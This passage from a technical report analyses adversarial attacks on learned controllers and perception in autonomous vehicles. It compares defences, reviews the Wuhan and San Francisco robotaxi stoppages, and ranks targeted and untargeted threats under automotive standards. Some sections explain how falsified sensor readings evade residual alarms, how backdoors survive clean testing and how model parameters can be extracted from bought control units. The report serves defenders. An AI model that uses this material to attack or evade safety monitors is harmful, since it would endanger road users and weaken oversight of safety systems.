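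Safety-critical equipment has to meet much stricter limits. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). *10B SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) lists the permitted probabilities of failure for functions that act only when needed, such as an emergency shutdown. The last column gives the number of failure-free runs needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below the upper end of the permitted range.

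| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 29 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 299 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

The comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the standard's figures are averages over all demands, whereas an attack study estimates the probability of failure once an attack is under way. If an attack accompanied one demand in 1,000 and always succeeded, it would add about 1 in 1,000 to the average probability of failure, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often attacks will occur.

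The International Federation of Airworthiness aims for less than one aircraft accident per 10 million hours. It assumes that 100 separate failure conditions can each cause a fatal accident, so it limits each condition to one occurrence per billion hours. Showing by testing alone that a condition meets this limit would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft. Engineers therefore also rely on analysis, redundancy and data on individual components.

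One published framework for image classifiers tries to avoid such long tests by attacking the model. It divides the number of misclassified images by the time the computer takes to process them:

λ = misclassified images / processing time.

It measures λ on ordinary images and on attacked ones, and treats the second value as an upper estimate of the failure rate in bad but natural conditions, such as dust on the lens. This is a quick way to compare two versions of a model, but a weak estimate of how often a machine will fail. Doubling the computer's speed doubles λ, although the car is no more dangerous. The attacks may also miss the worst errors, so the estimate isn't an upper bound. The estimate also counts every misclassification as a failure, whether or not it would have changed how the machine moved.

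The statistical bounds apply only to the tested attack under the tested conditions, and a better patch could make the same machine fail every time. Runs from nearly identical starting positions also provide less information than the same number of runs from varied positions.

### A minimum reporting set

A study of an untargeted attack should report at least:

- the attacker's knowledge, access and budget, and the exact criterion for success, including the threshold for numerical outputs;
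- results without an attack, with a harmless change of the same size and position, and with random noise of the same budget, all from the same starting conditions;
- the number of runs and failures behind every percentage, with a 95% confidence interval;
- the model error and action deviation, together with at least one closed-loop measure of the whole machine;
- the violation rate per step, the length of the runs, and how many ended early and why;
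- collisions as a share of all attempted runs, with the impact speed and the object hit, and the closest approach in the other runs;
- the time from the start of the attack to the first failure, and whether the machine recovered during the attack or after it;
- a breakdown by type of failure and situation, including the worst run as well as the average.

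## Which defences work whatever error the attacker causes?

A simple filter between the learned controller and the motor is the defence that depends least on the attacker's goal. It blocks any command that would put the machine in a state it can't recover from, whatever caused the command, but it needs accurate information about the machine's current state. Robust training, formal verification, anomaly detectors and redundant sensors also work without a guess about the attacker's goal, though each has a weakness. Robust aggregation and fresh test measurements offer similar protection against poisoned data. Several of these defences respond by bringing the machine to a safe stop, which is sometimes dangerous and may be what the attacker wants.

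### Training a controller to react less

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) adds a penalty to the training of a controller. Besides the usual loss, training has to keep this quantity small:

w · max D(π(s̃), π(s)), over every s̃ with ‖s̃ − s‖ ≤ ε.

As in the fourth section, s̃ is a false version of the true observation s. D measures how much the resulting actions differ, and w sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty limits changes of action in every direction, so the designer doesn't have to know which direction an attacker would choose. In the extreme case, the controller always gives the same command, which makes it impossible to attack through its sensors but also unable to balance a pole.

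Liu and colleagues tested the penalty on the six simulated safety tasks described in the fourth section. They compared it with their own method, which trains the robot on observations that an attacker has altered to maximise the robot's safety cost. The table shows the reward without an attack and the safety cost under the cost-maximising attack.

| Task | Reward, ordinary training | Reward, penalty | Reward, trained on attacks | Cost, ordinary training | Cost, penalty | Cost, trained on attacks |
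|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 561 | 534 | 506 | 184.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| Drone, running | 346 | 339 | 263 | 79.0 | 52.4 | 3.0 |
| Ant, running | 703 | 700 | 615 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 2.2 |
| Car, circling | 447 | 436 | 270 | 38.6 | 126.3 | 1.4 |
| Drone, circling | 707 | 600 | 310 | 24.1 | 72.8 | 0.9 |
| Ant, circling | 187 | 198 | 122 | 67.4 | 76.5 | 1.9 |

The penalty helped the running car a great deal and the running drone somewhat. In the other four tasks the cost under attack rose, and it more than tripled for the circling car. The circling drone's increase may be misleading, because the unprotected drone's flights probably ended early.

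The penalty did better against an attacker who only tried to change the action at risky moments, lowering the cost in five of the six tasks. This attack is close to the one the penalty is modelled on. The penalty probably failed against the cost-maximising attack because it limits the size of a change in the action regardless of how dangerous that change is, and even a small change can take a robot past a safety limit it is already close to. How well the penalty works therefore depends on the attacker's goal, even though its design assumes no particular goal.

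Training on attacked observations kept the cost at 3.0 or less in all six tasks. The running robots lost 10% to 24% of their reward and the circling robots lost 35% to 56%, though Liu and colleagues describe the rewards as still high in most tasks. They also prove that if a policy stays within its cost limit under the strongest cost-maximising attack, it will do so under every attack with the same budget.

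In practice, the attack used in training was not the worst case, because another attack with the same budget did more harm. When Liu and colleagues switched to the reward-maximising attack, the same hardened robots exceeded the cost threshold of 5 in five of the six tasks, with costs of up to 13.5. Larger budgets did much more damage to robots hardened in this way, as the fourth section described.

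Robust training can also fail outright. When Liu and colleagues combined the penalty with their two stronger attacks, the robot earned less than 30% of its normal reward in 4 of the 12 cases. The circling ant earned less than 1 instead of 187 and had no safety cost, presumably because it hardly moved. They add that attacking the robot throughout training would be expensive on real machines.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes alternating between training the controller and training an attacker against it. It also cites an earlier finding that, when observations may be false, there may be no optimal controller among those that use only the latest observation. A controller with memory might do better because it can compare a suspicious reading with earlier ones, much as the tracker did at the stop sign.

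### Proving that no small error causes a crash

Formal verification replaces trial attacks with a calculation that covers every input within the attacker's budget. If a sensor reads 1.0 and an attacker can change it by up to 0.1, the network's input lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The software computes the smallest and largest value that each neuron in the first layer can take, uses these ranges to compute the ranges for the next layer, and continues until it has a range for the command. A model of the plant turns the range of commands into a range of possible states at the next step, and the software repeats the calculation from those states.

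These ranges can easily become too wide to be useful. With the firm controller from the second section and no sensor error, a tilt between −1 and 1 degree always shrinks to between −0.5 and 0.5 at the next step. A calculation that treats the tilt and the command as unrelated adds the range of 1.1x, from −1.1 to 1.1, to the range of the command, from −0.6 to 0.6. The result is a range from −1.7 to 1.7, which keeps growing with each step although the real pole settles. Better methods account for larger tilts producing stronger corrections, but they require more computation.

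For a neural network controller that picks from a short list of commands, a tree search can find the exact size of the smallest sensor error that leads to a crash. In each state, a verification program finds the smallest error that would make the network pick each of the other commands. The search builds a tree of possible futures, always extending the branch that requires the smallest error, until it reaches an unsafe state. No smaller error can cause a crash from that starting state within the time covered, whatever the error's pattern or the attacker's goal.

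For a network that balances a pole on a cart, this method found a threshold of 1.6% of the sensors' range from one starting state, over 15 steps. A learned attack first succeeded at 1.65%, but the critical-point and strategically timed attacks from the fourth section needed 13.2% and 14.7%. Testing the controller only with those two attacks would have overestimated its tolerance about eightfold. For a network that keeps aircraft from colliding, the lowest threshold found was about 0.6%. In every system tested, the crash with the smallest error came from false readings at more than one step.

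The systems verified in this way are very small. The cart's state consists of four numbers, and the aircraft network had three uncertain inputs, whereas a camera image contains hundreds of thousands of numbers or more. With 16 possible commands, a tree 15 steps deep has about 10¹⁸ branches, although the search skips most of them. Simplifying the controller to make the search possible can also change the result, so a proof about one version may not apply to the other. For a formation-flying task, the search used a version with 16 commands, and the false readings that made it collide did not make the original, continuous controller collide.

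### Alarms that compare prediction with measurement

Many control systems run a model of the plant alongside the plant itself. At each step, the model predicts the next sensor reading, and the difference between the actual reading and the prediction is called the residual. Khazraei and colleagues describe the standard alarm, which for a single sensor has the form

alarm if z² / S > η,

where z is the residual, S is its normal variance and η is a threshold. The alarm responds to any reading that doesn't fit the model, so it needs no list of known attacks.

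The threshold depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept. If the alarm checks a reading ten times a second and 1% of normal readings set it off, it will sound about every ten seconds. For it to sound only once a day, no more than 1 in 864,000 normal readings can set it off. If the noise is normally distributed, this raises the threshold on the residual from 2.6 standard deviations to 4.9, so an attacker can cause a residual nearly twice as large without setting off the alarm.

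An attack that stays below the threshold can still do damage. Suppose a controller estimates the pole's tilt by correcting each prediction with a fraction L of the residual. Without noise, the error d in the estimate follows

d(t+1) = a·d(t) − L·z(t+1).

If |a| is below 1 and the residual never exceeds z_max, the lasting error is at most L·z_max / (1 − |a|). With a = 0.9, L = 0.5 and z_max = 0.2 degrees, this is 1 degree, five times the alarm threshold. With a = 1.1, the error has no such limit because it grows by itself. The theorem in the second section holds for this reason. It also implies that protecting a sensor that reveals the unstable motion is enough to restore a limit.

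Khazraei and colleagues trained neural networks to falsify sensor readings so that the controller's estimate would be as wrong as possible without setting off the alarm. The attack succeeded in simulations of a pendulum, a car and a drone. It is untargeted because an error in any direction counts. The attacker needed access to the controller's estimates, or a copy of its estimator, before the attack began. Simpler attacks based on a linear model of the machine worked only near the normal operating state. Further away, the model was too inaccurate and the attacks set off the alarm.

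Cameras require a different kind of detector because nobody can predict an image pixel by pixel. Sahu and colleagues trained a network to check whether images from three overlapping cameras fit together and whether each image fits the one before it. It correctly classified all 4,450 test samples as clean images, blur, ghost objects or stripes, taking 0.16 milliseconds per sample.

But the network had been trained on examples of all three attacks. Two methods that only checked whether images differed from clean ones detected the blur every time but couldn't distinguish the ghost-object images from clean ones. These methods come closer to a defence against arbitrary errors, but their results were much worse. Sahu and colleagues also assumed that the attacker didn't know about the detector.

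The perfect score doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. The test included 1,780 clean samples, so the result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 1 in 600. At 20 images a second, that would be a false alarm every 30 seconds, which would make a car that stopped at each one useless.

### A filter between the network and the motor

A run-time safety filter checks each command before the machine carries it out. In the pole example, the motor can save the pole as long as the tilt is below 10 degrees, so an engineer might set a stricter limit of 8. The filter predicts the next tilt, 1.1x + u. If the prediction is within 8 degrees, the motor carries out the learned controller's command. Otherwise, a simple backup controller pushes back at full strength.

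At a tilt of 6 degrees, the worst possible command leads only to 7.6, so the filter allows it. At 7 degrees, the same command would lead to 8.7, so the backup takes over and reduces the tilt to 6.7. At 8 degrees, the backup reduces the tilt to 7.8. The learned controller could therefore give the worst command at every step and the pole would never fall, although it might lean badly the whole time.

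The engineer has to verify only the plant model, the filter and the backup, which are far simpler than the network. But the guarantee fails if an attacker can falsify the filter's measurements. If the reading is stuck at 0 while the learned controller pushes at full strength in one direction, the filter predicts a tilt of 1 degree at every step, and the real pole passes 10 degrees at the eighth step. If the sensor error can't exceed 0.5 degrees, the filter can compensate by blocking any command with a predicted tilt above 7.45 degrees. The filter has to interfere with harmless commands more often as the possible error grows.

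The closest measured result for a car comes from Sahu and colleagues' simulations of the Interfuser agent. Its safety controller may have reduced the agent's losses under attack while causing unnecessary stops. Under continuous blur, the controller's constraints failed, and the car averaged about 5 metres from the centre of its lane. A plausible explanation is that the constraints apply to objects and lanes that the network itself has to recognise.

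Sahu and colleagues suggest switching to a backup controller that parks the car when the detector finds an attack, but they leave this to future work. The system would have to switch before the car reached a state from which the backup couldn't recover.

### When several sensors are better than one

Suppose a machine has three sensors and acts on the reading that at least two agree on. If each sensor is wrong in 1 reading out of 1,000 and the errors are independent, two or more will be wrong together in about 3 readings per million. Now suppose a common cause makes all three wrong in 10 readings per million. This cause accounts for only 1% of each sensor's errors, but the machine receives a wrong majority in about 13 readings per million, more than four times as many.

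Errors are most likely to be independent when the sensors use different physical principles, have separate power supplies and data links, and feed software written by different teams. Three cameras of the same model, running the same network, share most of their weaknesses. Even different types of sensor can fail together, as with the traffic cone in the first section that was shaped to escape detection by both camera and lidar. An attacker can also disturb two sensors at the same moment, so the probability that both fail by chance is a poor guide to the risk from a deliberate attack.

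A second sensor helps only if the software uses it to check the first. Sahu and colleagues' two driving agents had collisions in most of the attack settings even though their lidar worked normally. Both agents combine the sensor data inside a neural network, which doesn't necessarily give the intact sensor more weight when the other one is wrong. A separate check that compares only two sensors can show that they disagree but not which one is right, so the usual response is to slow down or stop.

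### Is a safe stop safe?

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped on the streets of Wuhan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) cites a WIRED report of at least three accidents.

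The cars may have been carrying out a safe stop. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states that they had lost contact with the company's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal-risk strategy" of stopping where they were, and that several rear-end collisions followed. It gives no source for this explanation. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reported the day after the incident that the cause was still under investigation. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) claims that the cars did not activate any emergency protocol, but from outside, a programmed stop in the lane would look much like a computer crash.

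In December 2025, a substation fire in San Francisco cut power to traffic lights. Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* explains that the US company's robotaxis were programmed to treat the dark junctions as four-way stops. Many stopped and didn't move on. Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day, and people had to clear about 60 of them from the road by hand, according to *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, an article on the Ukrainian site GSMinfo that summarises Fast Company magazine's review of public documents. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another held up a fire crew on its way to the burning substation.

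*Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes how holiday traffic alone stranded Waymo cars in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, some with flat batteries. A car without power can't drive away when the traffic clears, so it may need to be towed.

There is no public evidence that an attacker caused any of these three events. Deliberate acts against robotaxis have so far been cruder and more local. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which required no knowledge of the software. A Waymo car burned during a protest in Los Angeles in June 2025, but that was property damage unrelated to a fallback.

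The cone protests show how easily someone can misuse a safe stop. An attacker who wants to stop a car can use any error that sets off its monitor, so the attack is error-generic but failure-specific in the terms of the first section. A more sensitive monitor helps against an attacker who wants a collision, but it makes this attack easier. An attacker who could trigger the same fallback across a fleet, for example by cutting its data connection, might cause a stoppage like the one in Wuhan without fooling any neural network.

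Recovery also takes much longer than the stop itself. GSMinfo cites an estimate by George Mason University professor Missy Cummings that a robotaxi blockage takes about 20 minutes on average to resolve. At that rate, ten crews would need more than three hours to clear 100 cars. In San Francisco, the remote operators who normally help stuck cars were overwhelmed.

China suspended new licences for driverless cars after the Wuhan stoppage, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. By late July, it was authorising robotaxis again, San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. 凤凰网 describes a draft mandatory national standard that would require a car to respond reasonably with its own systems if it loses its connection or remote help.

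A car on a ring road might reasonably slow down, turn on its hazard lights and leave the traffic lanes before stopping. To do this, it needs working sensors and a working planner for perhaps another minute, which is realistic after a lost connection but less so when the monitor has just flagged the cameras as unreliable. A backup that uses only lidar or radar could cover some of these cases. It would have to be independent of the cameras and the main network, and engineers would have to test it in traffic with both switched off.

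## Should defenders put untargeted or targeted threats first?

Defenders should usually rank threats by the physical harm that could follow, whether or not the attacker chose that harm. One reason to put untargeted threats first is that protection against arbitrary errors covers more attackers and also helps against faults and bad weather. Targeted attacks, however, tend to do more harm when they succeed, and ordinary tests are less likely to reveal them. Whichever type comes first, defenders still have to work out which wrong output, in which situation, would injure somebody, and the car industry's risk assessments start from that question.

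### The case for untargeted first

With a given perturbation budget, an untargeted attacker has more ways to succeed than a targeted one and doesn't need to know what the planner or the brakes will do with the error. An untargeted attack is also enough for some motives. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) lists attacker motives from EVITA, a European research project on in-car network security. Someone who wants a reputation as a hacker, or wants to damage a manufacturer's, can use almost any visible failure. But an insurance fraudster who wants to provoke an accident needs another car's brakes or steering to fail at the right moment.

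Defences against arbitrary errors are also useful when nobody attacks. A run-time safety filter, for example, helps when dirt on the lens or heavy rain causes the error. This matters because rain is common and most cars may never be attacked. However, a detector trained to recognise three known attack patterns may not help with errors caused by fog.

Untargeted attacks don't clearly need less knowledge than targeted ones. Only four of the 21 papers in the review by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe attacks made without access to the network's internals. The review classes all four as targeted and only one of them, which projects images of people and signs onto the road, as untargeted too. Someone who wants a car to follow a false lane marking can paint one without knowing anything about the network's parameters.

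Secrecy may not keep that knowledge from attackers for long either. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, describe an attacker who buys a control unit of the same type on the parts market and examines it in a laboratory for as long as they like. The attacker may be able to copy the unit's software through an open debugging port, or work out a model's parameters by measuring the unit's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Since cars of one type often run the same model, one second-hand unit could give the attacker white-box knowledge of the model used across a whole fleet.

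### One proof for every attacker

The strongest theoretical reason to start with untargeted attacks is a containment argument. Let Δ be the set of all perturbations within a budget, z(δ) the machine's behaviour under the perturbation δ, and H the set of hazardous behaviours. Suppose an engineer proves that

z(δ) ∉ H for every δ in Δ.

A proof that no perturbation within the attacker's budget Δ causes a hazard also covers targeted attackers with the same budget, because they have to choose from the same perturbations. A proof against one targeted attack doesn't rule out other hazards. For example, even if no perturbation can steer the car into oncoming traffic, one might still steer it off the other side of the road.

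In the pole example from the second section, sensor errors of at most 0.1 degrees can't tilt the firm controller's pole by more than 0.12 degrees. Defenders can prove this limit without listing an attacker's possible aims, and it stops both an attacker who wants the pole to lean 0.15 degrees to the left and one who wants it to fall over in any direction.

For a single network, the same approach can be too strict. A proof that no perturbation changes any label would rule out every targeted misreading, including a stop sign read as a speed limit sign. But no such proof is possible if a perturbation can make the network confuse two makes of van. That mistake doesn't affect safety, so a car may be safe even if its network can't meet this standard.

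### What containment leaves open

The proof covers only the behaviours the engineer put in H. Diverting a delivery robot into a side street to rob it may not cause a safety hazard, so the proof doesn't exclude that attack.

A robustness proof also covers only one attack channel and one budget, meaning how much the attacker may change. A proof about faint changes to the image doesn't cover a backdoor, because the attacker has already altered the model, and a trigger such as a red mug is far larger than those changes. The certified limits in the sixth section do cover changes to training data, but with a separate budget.

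Surviving one untargeted attack does not prove that a system is robust, because the attack may have missed a worse perturbation. Even a successful attack can hide a more dangerous error. Suppose a small change to a stop sign makes the network read "give way", so the car slows and checks for traffic. A slightly larger change, still within the attack's budget, makes it read "speed limit 60". A tester who only runs an attack that stops at the first wrong label will record a misreading every time but perhaps never a collision. To find the hazard, they would have to target the dangerous label.

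The priority therefore depends on whether defenders are proving robustness or testing it. A proof that covers every perturbation within a budget also covers every targeted attack within that budget, but testers learn more from several attacks, each aimed at a different hazard, than from one attack that accepts any error. The experiments on learned controllers support targeted testing, since attacks that only changed the action often did less harm than attacks that maximised the safety cost.

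### The case for targeted first

An attacker who wants a particular crash can choose the model's error, the place and the moment to try to bring it about. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues judge targeted attacks "more effective" for this reason. They add that such attacks require deeper knowledge of the system, which attackers often lack. In the papers on untargeted attacks, researchers cause arbitrary errors and then observe what the vehicle does, with no guarantee that it will fail.

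This judgement is plausible, but the review doesn't test it. It classes 14 papers as targeted and five as untargeted, with one paper in both groups and three in neither, but doesn't compare their success rates. Such a comparison wouldn't be fair anyway, because the reviewers excluded papers that reported no system-level failure. SlowTrack, an untargeted attack, caused crashes in 95% of simulated runs. The reviewers also found that nearly every attack worked without inside knowledge of the rest of the vehicle, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that targeted attacks need deeper knowledge of it.

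Comparisons on the same machine are better evidence, and they suggest that knowing what is dangerous helps an attacker more than choosing a precise outcome. The redesigned stop-sign patches and the attacks that maximised safety cost were effective without aiming for a particular error. Defenders should therefore worry about attackers who are well informed even though they are untargeted in the usual sense.

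Stealth is a stronger reason to put targeted attacks first, at least for poisoning. Testing on clean data reveals a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor. In the experiment by Garg and colleagues, the defences that worked against untargeted attacks didn't reliably stop the backdoor. A company that already tests every release on clean data would probably gain more from extra work on backdoors than from another check on average accuracy.

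The same reasoning doesn't apply to evasion, because targeted and untargeted evasion attacks both begin after the release tests. A monitor that compares sensors responds to how much they disagree, whatever the attacker's aim. A well-informed attacker has an advantage only if a small disagreement is enough to cause harm.

Poisoning also requires access that most outsiders lack. Only three of the 21 papers involve an attacker who can tamper with training, for example through a break-in or an accomplice inside the company. But a manufacturer that hires another company to train its model gives that company the access needed to poison it.

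### How carmakers rank threats

Under ISO/SAE 21434, the car industry's cybersecurity standard, engineers carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment of the whole vehicle for type approval, the official permission to sell a vehicle type.

The analysis starts from assets, which are things worth protecting, and what could go wrong with them. In an example from Abouelnaga and Jakobs, the asset is the data sent to the brakes. The damage scenario is a collision after the car brakes fully at high speed for no reason, and the threat scenario is that an attacker forges messages to the brake controller.

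Engineers then make three ratings:

- Impact is negligible, moderate, major or severe. They rate it separately for safety, money, the vehicle's operation and privacy, and derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctions.
- Attack feasibility is very low, low, medium or high. The less effort an attack takes, the higher the rating.
- Risk is a whole number from 1 to 5, which combines the other two. In the example matrix that *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes, high feasibility and the worst impact give a 5.

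The ratings don't include whether an attack is targeted. A perturbation that fills the image with random false objects and one that places a single false car ahead are two attack paths to the same damage, since both can lead to needless full braking.

When several paths lead to one threat scenario, the standard's example gives the scenario the highest feasibility rating among them. Ten easy paths therefore count no more than one, which ignores the advantage an untargeted attacker gets from having more paths to choose from. If each of ten independent paths had a 10% chance of being used in a year, the chance that someone would use at least one would be about 65%.

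EVITA's older method gives an attack a higher severity score if it harms people in several vehicles, and it also accounts for how well a driver could still avoid the accident. Both factors matter for automated fleets, but the second needs rethinking for driverless cars because they have no driver to react.

### Why feasibility scores move so much

ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating feasibility but doesn't prescribe one. Breier and Hou explain that the most detailed method adds points for five kinds of effort.

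| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the component | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

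A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. The next table applies this scale to two imaginary roadside patches. Its ratings are invented, and its risk values come from the example matrix.

| | Untargeted patch | Patch for a chosen collision | The same patch after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed | 4 | 17 | 1 |
| Expertise | 3 | 6 | 3 |
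| Knowledge of the component | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total and feasibility | 8, high | 27, very low | 5, high |
| Impact | Moderate | Severe | Severe |
| Risk | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The untargeted patch ranks first until somebody publishes the targeted design. The order then reverses, even though neither the car nor the patch has changed. Breier and Hou found that ratings of hardware attacks also depend on what has been published, because the first attacker may need months to develop a method that others can copy from the published description. One attack, which disturbs a chip with electromagnetic pulses, received all four feasibility ratings, depending on what had been published and who the attacker was. With a major impact, its risk value ranged from 1 to 4. A difference of one or two points between an untargeted and a targeted threat therefore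 shouldn't decide a budget.

The other two methods have the opposite fault, because they give every physical attack the lowest rating, however easy it is. One considers only how the attacker reaches the component, and rates network attacks high and physical attacks very low. The other uses the exploitability score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which multiplies four numbers for access, complexity, privileges and user interaction. An attack that needs physical access can score at most 0.91, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low.

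A sticker on a road sign is hard to classify under these schemes because the attacker touches neither the car nor its network. An analyst who calls it a physical attack will rate it very low, even if it fools every car that passes.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort directly. They poisoned half the training images of a road-sign classifier, and its accuracy was 94% on the original data and 6% on the poisoned data. The attack took 21 steps and about 17 minutes, and used 9% of the processor's capacity and 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. They found no sound way to combine these figures into one number.

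The framework's damage score adds up four measures of classification performance, so it doesn't distinguish a dangerous misreading from a harmless one. The reported score is 4.62, but the listed values add up to 3.89. The framework also counts the steps needed to aim at a specific or a random label, which could show whether targeting takes more effort. But the case study tested only one attack, so it offers no comparison.

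### What the AI safety standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, published as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), gives guidance on AI in safety-related vehicle functions. It relies on two other standards for hazard analysis: ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but can't cope with a situation. Once engineers know the hazards, they can use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the AI component and build an argument that it meets them. It also classifies errors by their effect on safety. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

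According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, UL 4600 (an American safety standard for autonomous products) and ISO/PAS 8800 both emphasise how model errors lead to system failures and which kinds of input matter for safety. For stop-sign detection, this means giving more weight to misses near the braking distance than to average performance over the whole approach.

Translating a hazard into a limit on a network's errors is difficult in practice. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. It argues that this hasn't been done for level 3 systems, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request.

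A ranking by hazard can also leave out components that nobody considered dangerous. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* that components engineers have traditionally excluded from detailed safety analysis can still contribute to hazards when AI is involved. Such a component would be an attractive target, since it has probably had less testing.

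The analysis may also leave out attacks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) uses a fault tree, a diagram of the events that can combine to cause a failure, to link a learned sign detector to a failed alert. This kind of link is suitable for ranking errors, but the method assumes that the images contain no adversarial changes, so a defender would have to add a branch for them.

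### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products. The required measures include, where appropriate, protection against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause a mistake. This requirement does not distinguish between targeted and untargeted attacks. According to a non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the solutions should suit the system's risks and context, which is compatible with ranking threats by hazard.

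Article 15 has little direct force for cars and aircraft. Article 2(2) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, exempts products under the EU's vehicle-approval and aviation-safety laws from most of the Act's requirements, but the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under these laws. A carmaker's more immediate duty is therefore the risk assessment for type approval. A learned controller in a waterworks may fall directly under Article 15, because Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

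### An invented example

A defender can compare two threats by multiplying three probabilities:

score = likelihood × chance of a hazard × chance of going undetected.

Here, likelihood means the chance that someone successfully carries out the attack in a given year. The score leaves out severity, which the expected-harm formula in the seventh section includes. All the numbers below are invented.

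| | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Chance of a hazard | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Chance of going undetected | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.0006 | 0.0045 |

The untargeted attack is ten times as likely, but the targeted one scores 7.5 times as high. The untargeted attack would rank first if more than 15% of untargeted attacks caused a hazard, since at 15% its score is 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.0045, the same as the targeted attack's. The rate could easily exceed 15% with a less stable plant or a shorter distance to the car ahead. The untargeted attack would also rank first if the targeted attack's likelihood were below about 1 in 750, and nobody can currently estimate that likelihood well enough to tell 1 in 100 from 1 in 1,000.

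Comparing defences may be more useful than comparing threats. The two scores add up to 0.0051. Detecting every untargeted attack in time would remove 0.0006 of that, and halving the chance that the targeted attack goes undetected would remove 0.00225. A filter that made a hazard 80% less likely after either attack would remove 0.0041. With these numbers, the filter is the best of the three defences, and the defender can choose it without ranking the two threats.

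The score assumes that detection prevents the harm. This is too optimistic if the response is a safe stop in a dangerous place.

### How often do such attacks happen?

No one has reliably counted attacks on learned components in working machines. The number of papers is a poor substitute, because researchers choose attacks that are new or interesting. Of the 21 papers in the review, 18 concern cars and three concern drones, but the lack of papers on ships and tractors doesn't mean they are safe.

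Incident databases and surveys of companies can count only the attacks that somebody recognised. An untargeted attack that makes a car miss a sign looks much like an ordinary detection error, so these sources probably undercount such attacks. A backdoor that causes one odd crash and never appears again might be even harder to identify. Feasibility ratings can't correct the undercount, because they measure how much effort an attack takes, not whether anyone wants to carry it out.

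Interference with satellite navigation is a real-world analogue of untargeted attacks, although it doesn't exploit a learned model. Jammers in and near war zones have disrupted receivers on airliners and ships that weren't the intended victims. Attackers evidently use indiscriminate disruption when the equipment is cheap and they don't mind who else it affects. Crews can usually navigate by other means, so disrupting many receivers doesn't cause many accidents. Neither the frequency of this interference nor the harm it causes can be used to estimate the frequency or harm of attacks on neural networks.

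Attackers may also have easier options. Of ten published attacks on car components that Breier and Hou examined, seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update function, and only four included an attack on a cryptographic computation. They argue that a simpler way to get the same result can make a sophisticated attack irrelevant. For an attacker who wants to stop a robotaxi, putting a traffic cone on the bonnet is simpler than making an optimised patch, so defending only against the patch would achieve little.

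### Order of work for a road vehicle

1. List the hazards and the errors that could cause each one, such as missing a pedestrian within the braking distance.
2. Add an independent check for nearby obstacles that uses radar or lidar and doesn't share the main network. It can brake for a pedestrian whatever made the network miss them.
3. Test the whole car in closed loop with attacks aimed at each hazard on the list, and repeat the tests with random noise as a baseline.
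4. Test every update on the same clean dataset, with separate results for rare situations, and release it to a few cars first.
5. Control who can change the training data and the model, mainly to prevent backdoors.
6. Rehearse a stoppage of many cars at once, including how crews would clear the road.

Roadside evasion comes before poisoning here because far more people can put up a sticker than can access the training data. If an outside company trains the network, the fifth step should move to second.

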